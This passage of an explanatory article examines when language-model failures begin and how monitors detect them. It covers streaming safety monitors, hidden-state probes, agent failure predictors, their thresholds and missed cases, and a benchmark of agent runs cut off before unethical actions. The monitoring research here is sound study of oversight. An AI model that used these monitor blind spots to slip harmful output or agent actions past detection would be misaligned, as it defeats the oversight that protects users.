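# When a language model's failure begins: onset, visible symptoms and early warning

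## What does it mean for a failure to begin before it shows?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Software then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a response ends in a wrong answer or starts repeating one sentence endlessly, the trouble usually began earlier, while the text still looked fine. That starting point is the onset of the failure. Researchers want to find it because a program that raised an alarm early enough could stop the response or have the model rewrite the passage.

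Most of the experiments use fairly small models with public weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Part of the evidence is inside the model, and outside researchers cannot read it through the services that sell access to the largest systems.

### One token after another

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the probability of the next token as

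$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_t[v])}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_t[v'])}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the text before position $t$, including the model's own earlier output, $z_t[v]$ is the model's score for candidate token $v$, and the fraction turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A guess chosen with a probability of 0.3 becomes part of the text in the same way as a fact chosen with a probability of 0.99, and the model uses both to compute the probabilities for the next token.

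A mistake can keep shaping later text that reads well. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured what happens around the first unsupported claim in long factual answers, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size). The model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads probability over candidate tokens, jumps at that claim and falls halfway back within a single token, even though the claim stays in the text.

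An older experiment shows that an early answer can influence what a model writes after it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. A gap in knowledge is a poor explanation for the mistakes they could identify.

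Many newer models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) tested how much the opening of a trace matters by taking the first 15% of the tokens from wrong answers and having models continue from there. Accuracy fell by up to 27.5%, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on a school mathematics competition. Openings from correct answers raised accuracy by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening rarely helped the models recover. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) likewise found that accuracy kept dropping as the misleading opening grew longer.

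According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model can bypass, correct or propagate an error in its trace. In one example of propagation, A stood left of B and B stood left of C, but the researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-IT a line saying that A must be to the right of C. The model continued with the order C, A, B and picked its answer to match.

A mistake in a model's reasoning is far from certain to lead to a wrong answer, though. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and plain noise into correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, then had each model continue eight times. The models mostly recovered, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations, and early insertions did more harm than late ones. This was a mild test, because the researchers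 kept only problems that every model had solved and each trace was correct up to the insertion. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied mistakes that four models of 4 to 120 billion parameters made unprompted on harder mathematics. In 89% of 484 failures, later checking never revised the original mistake. That figure covers only traces that ended wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models recover from such mistakes.

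Whether early errors lead to later ones also depends on the kind of model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the more new ones the models made. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

### Hidden states, probes and monitors

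To produce each token, a model passes its input through a stack of layers, often about thirty in the models studied here. For each token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Users don't see hidden states in the model's output, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from these vectors. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use about the simplest kind:

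$$p(\text{error} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues trained it on traces for 100 mathematics problems, labelling each trace by whether its final answer was wrong. The labels don't indicate where a trace went wrong, so a high score at some step means that the trace resembles traces that fail, and the step itself may be sound.

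*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that computes a score at every token while the model is running, using what is available at that moment. The monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold, and the first token whose score reaches the threshold is the first alarm. The score can come from a probe, the token probabilities or the text alone.

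Researchers usually rate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random failing case ranks above a random sound one. Suppose a probe scores three failing traces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound traces 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three sound scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The failing trace therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yuan and colleagues' probe reached 0.79 on Qwen2.5-3B when given only the first step of each trace, though with 89 traces the 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84.

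AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and when each trace counts once, by its highest score, it doesn't depend on when that score occurs either. Moving every high score from the start of a trace to its last line would leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Four events

Discussions of failing responses easily run together four events that can fall at different places.

The onset is the position at which the failure begins, under a definition that must be stated. The first change in an internal signal is the point where a quantity read from the running model departs from its usual range. The symptom is the first position at which a specified observer, reading only the text, can tell that something is wrong. The wrong answer, if there is one, comes last.

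These events need not come in that order. An internal signal can be present before the model has written anything. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) used linear classifiers on GPT-oss-20B's hidden states at the last token of the question to distinguish questions the model could solve from those it could not, with about 98% accuracy. Such a signal reflects how hard the question is for the model rather than a faulty step, since the model has not taken any steps yet.

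### A constructed example

The following ten-step solution is invented, and no model wrote it. The problem: triangle ABC has sides AB = 13, BC = 4 and CA = 15. The perpendicular from A meets the line CB, extended beyond B, at the point D. How long is BD? (The correct answer is 5.)

| Step | What the solution states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13² + 4² is less than 15², so the angle at B is obtuse and D does lie beyond B. | Sound |
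| 2 | Let BD = x. Then CD = x + 4. | Sound |
| 3 | Triangles ABD, ABC and ACD share the same height, AD = h. | Sound |
| 4 | To find x, use the fact that the area of ACD equals the areas of ABD and ABC together. | True, but it holds for every x |
| 5 | ½h(x + 4) = ½hx + ½h·4 | True |
| 6 | Divide by ½h and bring everything to the left: (x + 4) + (x + 4) = 0. | Sign error: the plus between the brackets should be a minus |
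| 7 | 2x + 8 = 0 | Follows from step 6 |
| 8 | 2x = −8 | Follows from step 7 |
| 9 | x = −4 | A negative length |
| 10 | A length is positive, so BD = 4. | Wrong answer |

When the symptom appears depends on the reader. A mathematician may notice a problem at step 4 and will almost certainly notice one at step 6. A pupil who skims the algebra may notice only at step 9, because a length cannot be negative. A user who sees just the final line gets "BD = 4", a plausible length, so for that user the response may contain no symptom.

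People reading a reasoning trace often work backwards. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting such traces, describes a study participant who was given a trace of 97 steps. She started at the answer and followed the chain of steps it depended on, looking for the error that had "polluted" the rest. Along the way, she found that the model had repeatedly recomputed the same digits. Someone reading from the top could have become suspicious at those passages, long before reaching the answer.

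There is a good case that the failure began at step 6. Every line before it is true, and a teacher marking the solution line by line would mark the first error there. Zhu and colleagues define the onset as the change from a valid segment to an invalid one, which also puts it at step 6.

But with the sign corrected, step 6 becomes (x + 4) − (x + 4) = 0, which simplifies to 0 = 0. The area equation holds for every value of x, so even careful algebra cannot find x from it. Finding x requires a different method, such as applying Pythagoras to both right-angled triangles, where 13² − x² = 15² − (x + 4)² gives x = 5. On this view the failure began at step 4, when the solution took an approach that does not lead to the answer.

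Whether that view holds up depends on the model. If the model usually drops the area plan once it stalls, step 4 was a detour, but if it hardly ever does, step 4 is where a correct answer became unlikely. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines the start of such failures this way, as the step from which almost no freshly sampled continuations reach a correct answer. Its example is a trace with a valid approach followed by a sign error, and the sign error is the start on either view. With the area plan, the two views give different starting points because the approach itself is flawed.

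Chen and colleagues also come close to choosing step 4. They look for the earliest "wrong commitment", such as an erroneous assumption or an unjustified leap that constrains everything after it, and distinguish it from minor arithmetic slips. A strict reader could reply that step 4 states nothing false. Its only error is the unspoken expectation that the equation will determine x.

In tests of a monitor, the choice of onset determines whether an alarm counts as an early warning. An alarm at step 5 is one step early if the onset is step 6, but one step late if the onset is step 4.

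### Three kinds of failure

Researchers can place the start of some failures much more precisely than others.

Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same passage over and over until it reaches its length limit, have the clearest start. De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first token of the first loop, in responses from Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Nothing repeats until the second pass begins, so the onset comes before the symptom by definition, and people can label it only in hindsight. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers then checked its work. They agreed that a response had looped in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but kept its exact starting point in only 74% to 92% of those.

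Hallucinated spans are stretches of text that state something false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. Chakrabarti takes the first unsupported claim as the onset, which can be as exact as a single name or date, provided that support is judged against an outside source. The starting point can still be somewhat unclear. If a model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" about a bridge that opened in 1937, the false token is in the year, but the words "opened in" had already made it almost certain that some year would follow, whether or not the model had reliable information about it.

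The start of wrong reasoning is the hardest of the three to locate. Researchers identify the step where it begins, but they divide reasoning into steps of different lengths. Zhu and colleagues start a new step at every blank line, while Subhnil and colleagues merge pieces of text until each step holds at least 400 tokens, enough for several paragraphs. They also note that annotators can disagree about which step is wrong.

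Some reasoning failures may have no single starting point. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict wrong answers from token probabilities over longer and longer openings of a trace. For some combinations of model and benchmark, the prediction was best at an early "commitment point" and got worse with more text. For others, it kept improving to the end, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty. They chose each commitment point from a few fixed lengths between 128 and 2,048 tokens, using many responses to one benchmark, so it does not mark the onset of failure in any individual trace.

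## Why does it matter how early an alarm comes?

An alarm can only prevent damage that has not happened yet. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset of a failure and the first alarm after it. The damage done during that delay depends on whether the output appears on a user's screen, triggers actions in other software, or stays in a reasoning trace that nobody reads until the end. An alarm before the onset has a lead time instead of a delay, and it leaves a chance to prevent the failure altogether.

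### Which losses can be undone?

Chat services usually stream their text, so users see each word almost as soon as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two poor options for a service that checks only finished responses. The service can display the text at once and withdraw it if it fails the check, or it can hold the text back until the check is done, which makes every user wait. By the time it withdraws a response, the user may already have read or copied the dangerous part.

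A buffer makes this loss reversible. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a system in which one model writes the next sentence while a second checks the text so far, and users see only sentences that have passed. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, tried a 40-token buffer in which an alarm made the model go back and rewrite the passage, up to five times. This added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 101 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. An alarm that comes after the onset is still in time if the delay is shorter than the buffer.

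Agents are harder to protect this way. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a shop's order system. It can often reverse a change to a file, but it cannot unsend an email. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated retail task in which the customer preferred exchanging a pair of boots to returning them if the agent could not do both. One agent tried the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange, so an alarm one step later would have been too late.

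Even where each action is reversible, a failed agent can waste a lot of work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents and estimated the decisive step in each, the point at which the agent lost the task. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In a run of the median length, 75 steps, the agent would then continue for another 54. Waiting for visible trouble doesn't always help, because in seven of the 47 runs no explicit sign of failure followed the first edit. Those agents usually submitted a patch that did not fix the problem.

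When a failure wastes only computation, the waste grows gradually as the alarm is delayed, and even a late stop saves the rest of the run. The repetition loops that De Negri and colleagues studied ran to a limit of 4,096 tokens. If such a loop starts at token 1,000 and the alarm comes 500 tokens later, stopping there saves almost 2,600 tokens. For agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an early failure predictor called EarlyEval, whose developers report 13–26% fewer steps at 89–97% accuracy.

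### What counts as a timely alarm in streamed text?

Li and colleagues built a monitor that scores each token for harmfulness as the response arrives. It is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. To train it, they needed labels for individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each response, and the researchers then labeled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. They chose this crude rule after two more direct methods gave poor labels.

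The monitor stops the response at the first token $i$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k$$

Here $c_j$ is the score of token $j$, $\theta$ is the threshold for calling a token harmful, and $k$ is the number of harmful tokens the operator will tolerate. Li and colleagues needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens on average, and they stopped over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30%.

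Both figures are measured from the start of the response, so they don't show how much harmful text the user had already seen. The harmful responses in the dataset average about 21 sentences, so a stop at 18% would fall in the fourth sentence of an average response. If that response turned harmful in the first sentence, the stop would come about three sentences late.

Zhao and colleagues tried to label the onset itself. From each token in an unsafe response, several models wrote continuations, which a safety classifier then judged. The boundary was the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a large language model, shown only the text so far, judged it already unsafe. A model inclined to give harmful instructions may do so after almost any opening, so the first condition alone could place the boundary at a harmless word such as "The".

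All text before the boundary is labeled "safe", so training discourages the monitor from raising an alarm before harmful text appears. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses to test the monitor's timing. They marked sentences because people rarely agree on the exact token. The monitor's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Responses that included a reasoning trace were harder, and for these Zhao and colleagues report detection within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

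Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train their monitor to forecast harm instead. Its target is the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given the request $x$ and the text so far:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{O}(x, y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\right]$$

In this formula, $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation and $\mathcal{O}$ is a safety judge's score for the complete text, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the average from 16 continuations, four from each of four models. A response that promises bomb instructions but has not yet given any can therefore get a high score, even though a boundary detector may still classify it as safe.

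They tested it on the same 813 responses, but counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. Their monitor was on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% of the responses entirely. The Qwen3Guard monitor of the same size was on time in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9% of the responses.

De Negri and colleagues distinguish detection, which comes once a failure is under way, from early warning, which comes before it. The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on the same alarm. Suppose a response has ten equally long sentences and becomes unsafe partway through the fourth:

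| First alarm | Share of the response read (Li and colleagues) | Inside the unsafe sentence? (Zhao and colleagues) | On time? (Kavumba and colleagues) | Task served (De Negri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 2 | 20% | No | Yes | Early warning |
| End of sentence 4 | 40% | Yes | Yes | Detection |
| End of sentence 6 | 60% | No | No | Detection |

The 813 responses can't show which monitor warns earlier, because in 91% of them the first sentence is already unsafe, which leaves almost no room for an alarm before it. Every response in the set is also unsafe, so a monitor that flagged the first word of every response would never be late. Kavumba and colleagues therefore checked for false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble answers to unsafe requests. Their monitor wrongly stopped 4.5% of these, and the Qwen3Guard monitor wrongly stopped 4.6%.

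The delay comes mostly from waiting for enough text to judge, and the monitors' computing time adds little. In the same study, each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, less than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs to write one token.

### Early compared with what?

Researchers often have records of many agent runs but know only whether each one succeeded. Huang and colleagues trained a monitor on such records from four benchmarks, which include web browsing, customer service and command-line tasks. After each step, a small network that keeps a running summary of the steps so far estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next $H$ steps. In the training data, a failed run of length $T$ gets a positive label at step $t$ only if $T - t \le H$. Earlier steps get a negative label, even if the agent has already made the mistake that causes the failure.

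The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm. On new runs, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They then measured how early the first alarm came at step $A$:

$$\text{lead} = \frac{T - A}{T}$$

In one example, a failed run has 20 steps and the first alarm comes at step 13, so the lead is 7/20, or 35%. Missed failures count as a lead of zero in the average.

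This lead is measured against the end of the run, not the onset. In that example, the alarm was seven steps late if the fatal mistake came at step 6 and two steps early if it came at step 15, but the formula gives 35% in both cases. Across the four benchmarks the average lead was 15% to 39%, while the coding agents described above typically lost the task with 72% of the run left. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but many of these alarms may have come after the decisive step.

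Even so, this kind of lead helps distinguish monitors that leave some time to act from those that leave none. On three of the benchmarks, a simple anomaly detector caught every failed run at the same false-alarm target, but its lead was only 4% to 8%, or one to two and a half steps in a run of 30.

A longer horizon $H$ gives earlier alarms. On the command-line benchmark, Huang and colleagues got a lead of 22% with a horizon of three steps and 62% with no limit. But a monitor that predicts eventual failure can do well by recognising difficult tasks. Every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs, and the researchers did not measure performance on unseen tasks. To separate task difficulty from run-level failure, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses a control that scores each run by how often other attempts at the same task failed,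 without seeing the run itself. Such a predictor can raise an alarm before the agent's first step, but that alarm contains no information about what went wrong in the particular run.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) measures from an event inside the run. It contains records of agents carrying out tasks, cut off before the first openly unethical action. A model must predict whether such an action will follow, answering with a yes or no or with a rating from 0 to 5. However, earlier steps may already have prepared for that first visible offence. The cut-off point is also set in advance, whereas a running monitor has to decide at each step whether it has enough evidence.

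### The cost of alarming early

An early alarm is based on less evidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of an agent's uncertainty on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a run, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85 only when the run was complete. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, perhaps because their monitor learned from the actions and tool results in earlier runs of the same tasks.

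Partial text can also make a harmless response look dangerous. A passage on how a poison works may be the start of an explanation of the antidote. According to *FreoStream* (2026), monitors that work without the later text often block sensitive but harmless content. Li and colleagues measured this with a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on finished responses. It passed 93% of harmless responses when given the full text, but only 63% when run on the text as it was generated. Their own monitor, trained for partial text, passed 98%, so much of the loss came from training the classifier on finished responses. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that their streaming monitor scored only about two points lower than the version that reads the full text.

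Operators can reduce false alarms if they accept more missed or late detections. When Li and colleagues required more harmful tokens before stopping, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses caught fell from 99% to 91%. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time alarms rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms on harmless responses also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

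A better predictor can make alarms both earlier and more accurate. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) compared methods on five datasets of dialogues and agent runs. A simple predictor of eventual failure raised alarms early but could not match the accuracy of methods that raised them later. Adding a learned estimate of which turns contain evidence of failure gave higher accuracy and a better trade-off between accuracy and earliness on all five datasets.

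False alarms also do harm, because they interrupt work that was going well. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports false alarms on only four of 169 sound runs, and three of the four followed the same pattern. In one of those three, a group of agents had to evaluate an algebraic expression that equals 11. The checking agent got 13 and marked the answer as wrong. It redid the algebra in the next step and got 11, but the monitor had already raised the alarm. This could be a common problem for monitors that react to any mistake, because the models in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata's experiment often recovered from planted errors.

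Someone therefore has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. De Negri and colleagues leave this choice to whoever deploys the monitor, and note that for harmful text it may make more sense to limit the share of failures missed. The limit on false alarms sets the monitor's threshold, and a monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. If the limit is 5% of sound cases, a failing case that scores higher than 94% of them raises no alarm, even though it adds almost as much to the AUROC as one that scores higher than all of them.

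*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found this problem in agent monitors that combine hidden states with information visible from outside. On one dataset the AUROC was 0.957, but the monitor caught only 64% of target cases at a 5% false-alarm limit and 74% at a 10% limit, short of the 80% minimum set for both before the study began. On 762 requests unlike those in training, adding hidden states raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 62% to 71%. The remaining misses at that limit were mainly target cases whose scores overlapped with those of the most suspicious-looking sound cases.

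## How is the first wrong step in a written solution identified?

In written reasoning, researchers usually treat the first invalid step as the onset of failure and time alarms against it. This is the earliest step that contains an error when judged on its own content and what comes before it. In the ten-step triangle solution, it is step 6, which contains the sign error.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a test of this skill whose format later benchmarks have copied. A model receives a mathematics problem and a solution divided into steps $s_0$ to $s_{n-1}$, and must return a single number:

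$$i \in \{-1, 0, 1, \ldots, n-1\}$$

A number marks the position of the earliest error in each solution, counted from zero, or is −1 if every step is correct. The test has 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote for questions ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems. A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misused concept, or if it omits a justification that the solution needs.

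The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to mark. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then writes 5x = 10, the second line is correct arithmetic but a false statement about the problem, so two careful markers could disagree about whether to count it as an error.

Other benchmarks settle the question with an explicit rule. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers recent olympiad problems, also counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026), which deals with written proofs, still targets a single step but defines it as the earliest one that makes the proof unreliable. Under that definition, a false remark that the proof never uses might not count.

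### How well can models find it?

The usual score combines two success rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies exactly the right step, and $b$ is the share of correct solutions that it marks as correct. A model that marks every solution as flawed gets $b = 0$ and therefore a score of zero.

The 2024 results are now out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini led at the time, and the best open-weight model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about level with GPT-4o. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same mathematics problems and on 3,595 solutions from science and logic. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 83.4 on the mathematics but averaged only 63.8 on the science and logic. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 on the mathematics and 50.1 on the science and logic when it answered directly, and 80.1 and 58.9 when it reasoned at length first.

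Models also differ in whether they tend to place the first error too early or too late. On the flawed science and logic solutions, GPT-5.5 picked a step before the true first error in 41.7% of cases and went past the error in 18.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model trained to score individual steps, picked too early a step in only 16.6% of cases but went past the error in 56.7%. Researchers who use such models to label onsets will carry these biases into their results. If the labels are too late, an alarm that came after the error can look like an early warning.

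Long reasoning traces are harder to judge than short solutions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, from models such as DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace into sections, about 16 on average, and had annotators mark every faulty section rather than just the first. The best judge in early 2025, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 of only 40.8 at finding these sections, and prompted judges did worse as the traces got longer.

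Newer models look much better on hard problems. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites a score of 85.8 for GPT-5 on *Hard2Verify*, against 35 to 60 for the strongest process reward models. But this score combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of correct steps passed, so a judge can score well without finding the first wrong step. Suppose a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 6 and every later step depends on that mistake. A judge that flags only steps 8 to 20 catches 13 of the 15 wrong steps and passes all five correct ones. It scores 93, even though it places the first error two steps late.

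A judge can also locate an error by luck. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore presents a benchmark of research-level proofs in which the judge must both locate the error and give the right reason for it.

### Knowing the answer changes where judges look

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how the information given to a judge affects where it places the first error. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Of these, 107 contained an error, including 24 that still reached the correct answer. Eight language models then acted as judges, including Gemini, which had also written some of the solutions.

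In the blind condition, a judge saw the problem and the whole solution. In the hinted condition, it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this answer might be wrong. In the certified condition, the prompt called the same answer known to be correct. The average of the two success rates, flagging flawed solutions and passing sound ones, rose from 0.637 to 0.712 with the hint and to 0.796 with certification. Finding the error was harder:

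| Where the judge put the first error | Blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the true first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On it | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| After it | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Nowhere (error missed) | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Seeing the answer mostly helped the judges recognize that a solution contained an error. Among the flawed solutions in which they named a step, the share where they named the first wrong step rose only from 42% to 45%, while the share where they named a later step rose from 34% to 42%. Judges that work backwards from a wrong result would be expected to place the error too late, but the experiment cannot confirm that these judges worked that way.

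Yeadon and colleagues also tested the answer's influence separately from the quality of the reasoning. They gave judges solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were told the truth. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact wrong step when it had not been told whether the answer was correct. In 98 of those cases, the false assurance made it pass the solution.

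Conversely, when the judges received a wrong answer labeled as the certified one, the share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step inside the reasoning, although the reference labels listed no error there. A prompt that presupposes an error can therefore lead a judge to identify a first wrong step in a sound solution.

A wrong answer key can produce false onset labels, because labelling often starts from the answer. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells a model that its final answer is incorrect, so at least one step must contain an error. It then asks the model for the originating step, "not just the symptom". The model has to name a step even if the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged the reference answer wrong or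 physically defective in 16. They corrected the affected answers that remained in their study.

### How much hindsight does a label need?

A labeller who reads only up to the current step isn't influenced by later steps but may miss the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that checking forwards often means mistaking the symptom for the onset.

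The method checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether the next step can build on it. If a step is supported but the next step can't build on it, the method cuts the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. A language model then proposes up to five possible sources of the inconsistency, rewrites each one and checks whether that removes it.

On 400 school-level solutions from ProcessBench with naturally occurring errors, the method located more first errors than a forward-only checker with three of four models, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and tied with the fourth. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained the most, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 97% to 91%. The clearest support for the method comes from an arithmetic task with planted errors and adjustable depth. The two methods scored about the same on the smallest problems, but on the largest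 the method scored 56.5% and the forward-only checker 46.6%.

These results describe what a checker notices. The onset does not depend on when readers notice it, so a study can legitimately use later text to locate it. However, a study is mistaken if it treats the resulting onset label as something a monitor could have known at the time.

In Yeadon and colleagues' step-by-step condition, judges saw only the text up to the current step and had to decide whether that step introduced the first error. They found the exact step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% when they read the whole solution blind. Hiding the later text may not be the only reason for the lower rate, because judges also had to make a separate decision at every step, and one early false alarm made the result wrong. The highest rate, 41.8%, came when judges committed to a blind verdict and could then revise it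 after seeing the certified answer.

### How far do people agree?

People who agree that a solution is flawed often disagree about where the error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether there was an error 86% of the time, but on the exact step only 43% of the time. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the step to 64%.

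In the main study, physicists checked 174 of the solutions for the first wrong step, and a debate between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced a second set of labels. Where both sets had a step labeled, the steps matched 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected from random placement. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

Larger benchmarks report better agreement partly because they discard the difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they hesitated so much on the hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and if they disagreed, more joined until three agreed, up to a total of five. The researchers still discarded about 30% of solutions. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all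 agreed on 67% of those for school problems but only 48% of those for the hardest olympiad set.

For the science and logic benchmark, Sun and colleagues let annotators read each other's reasons and change their minds over two rounds. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the solutions they kept, and they discarded about 15%. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also makes the final labels look more certain than the first readings were.

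This limits what anyone can conclude from small lead times. If two experts often choose neighbouring steps, an alarm one step before the labelled onset may fall on the step the other expert would have chosen. The discarded cases probably include many failures with a gradual or disputed beginning, so a monitor's timing on the remaining cases may look more precise than it would be in use.

### Do most reasoning failures begin early?

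Zhu and colleagues used step labels to study when failures start. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the American mathematics competitions AMC and AIME. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment between blank lines as valid (1) or invalid (0), with human checks on its work. Zhu and colleagues then placed an onset at segment $s_k$ whenever

$$\mathcal{O}(s_{k-1}) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \mathcal{O}(s_k) = 0$$

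where $\mathcal{O}$ is the judge's verdict. More than 85% of onsets fell within the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of failed traces contained exactly one invalid segment. After an onset, the model usually kept going for a long time with plausible reasoning that relied on the mistake.

The first figure counts onsets, and one trace can have several. Under this rule, a trace with the verdicts valid, invalid, valid, invalid has two onsets. A trace whose first segment is invalid has no onset unless it later becomes valid and then invalid again. So the 85% is not the percentage of failed traces that began to fail early.

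Measuring position as a share of the trace also makes onsets look earlier in long traces. An error in segment 12 is 60% of the way through a 20-segment trace but only 12% through a 100-segment one. Failed traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because of what the model wrote after the mistake. This extra text may account for some of the concentration of onsets early in the trace.

Zheng and colleagues also found many errors in the opening steps, but this is weak evidence that errors tend to come early, because their flawed solutions averaged only five to nine steps. On the school problems, a large share of errors fell in the first four steps, which make up most of a typical solution.

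A deeper difficulty is that Zhu and colleagues describe the labels in two ways. They call a segment valid if it is logically sound given the problem and the earlier segments, which is a local test. They also call a segment invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the correct answer, which is a test of consequences. If the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and corrects it two lines later, the segment fails the first test but passes the second. A judge has to know how the trace turned out to apply the second test, so the definition involves some hindsight.

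The word "introduces" also affects the 43.5% figure. A long passage that follows correctly from one false premise adds no new error, so the trace can count as having a single invalid segment, while under the rule in *Hard2Verify* it could contain dozens of wrong steps.

### Does the entropy spike come first?

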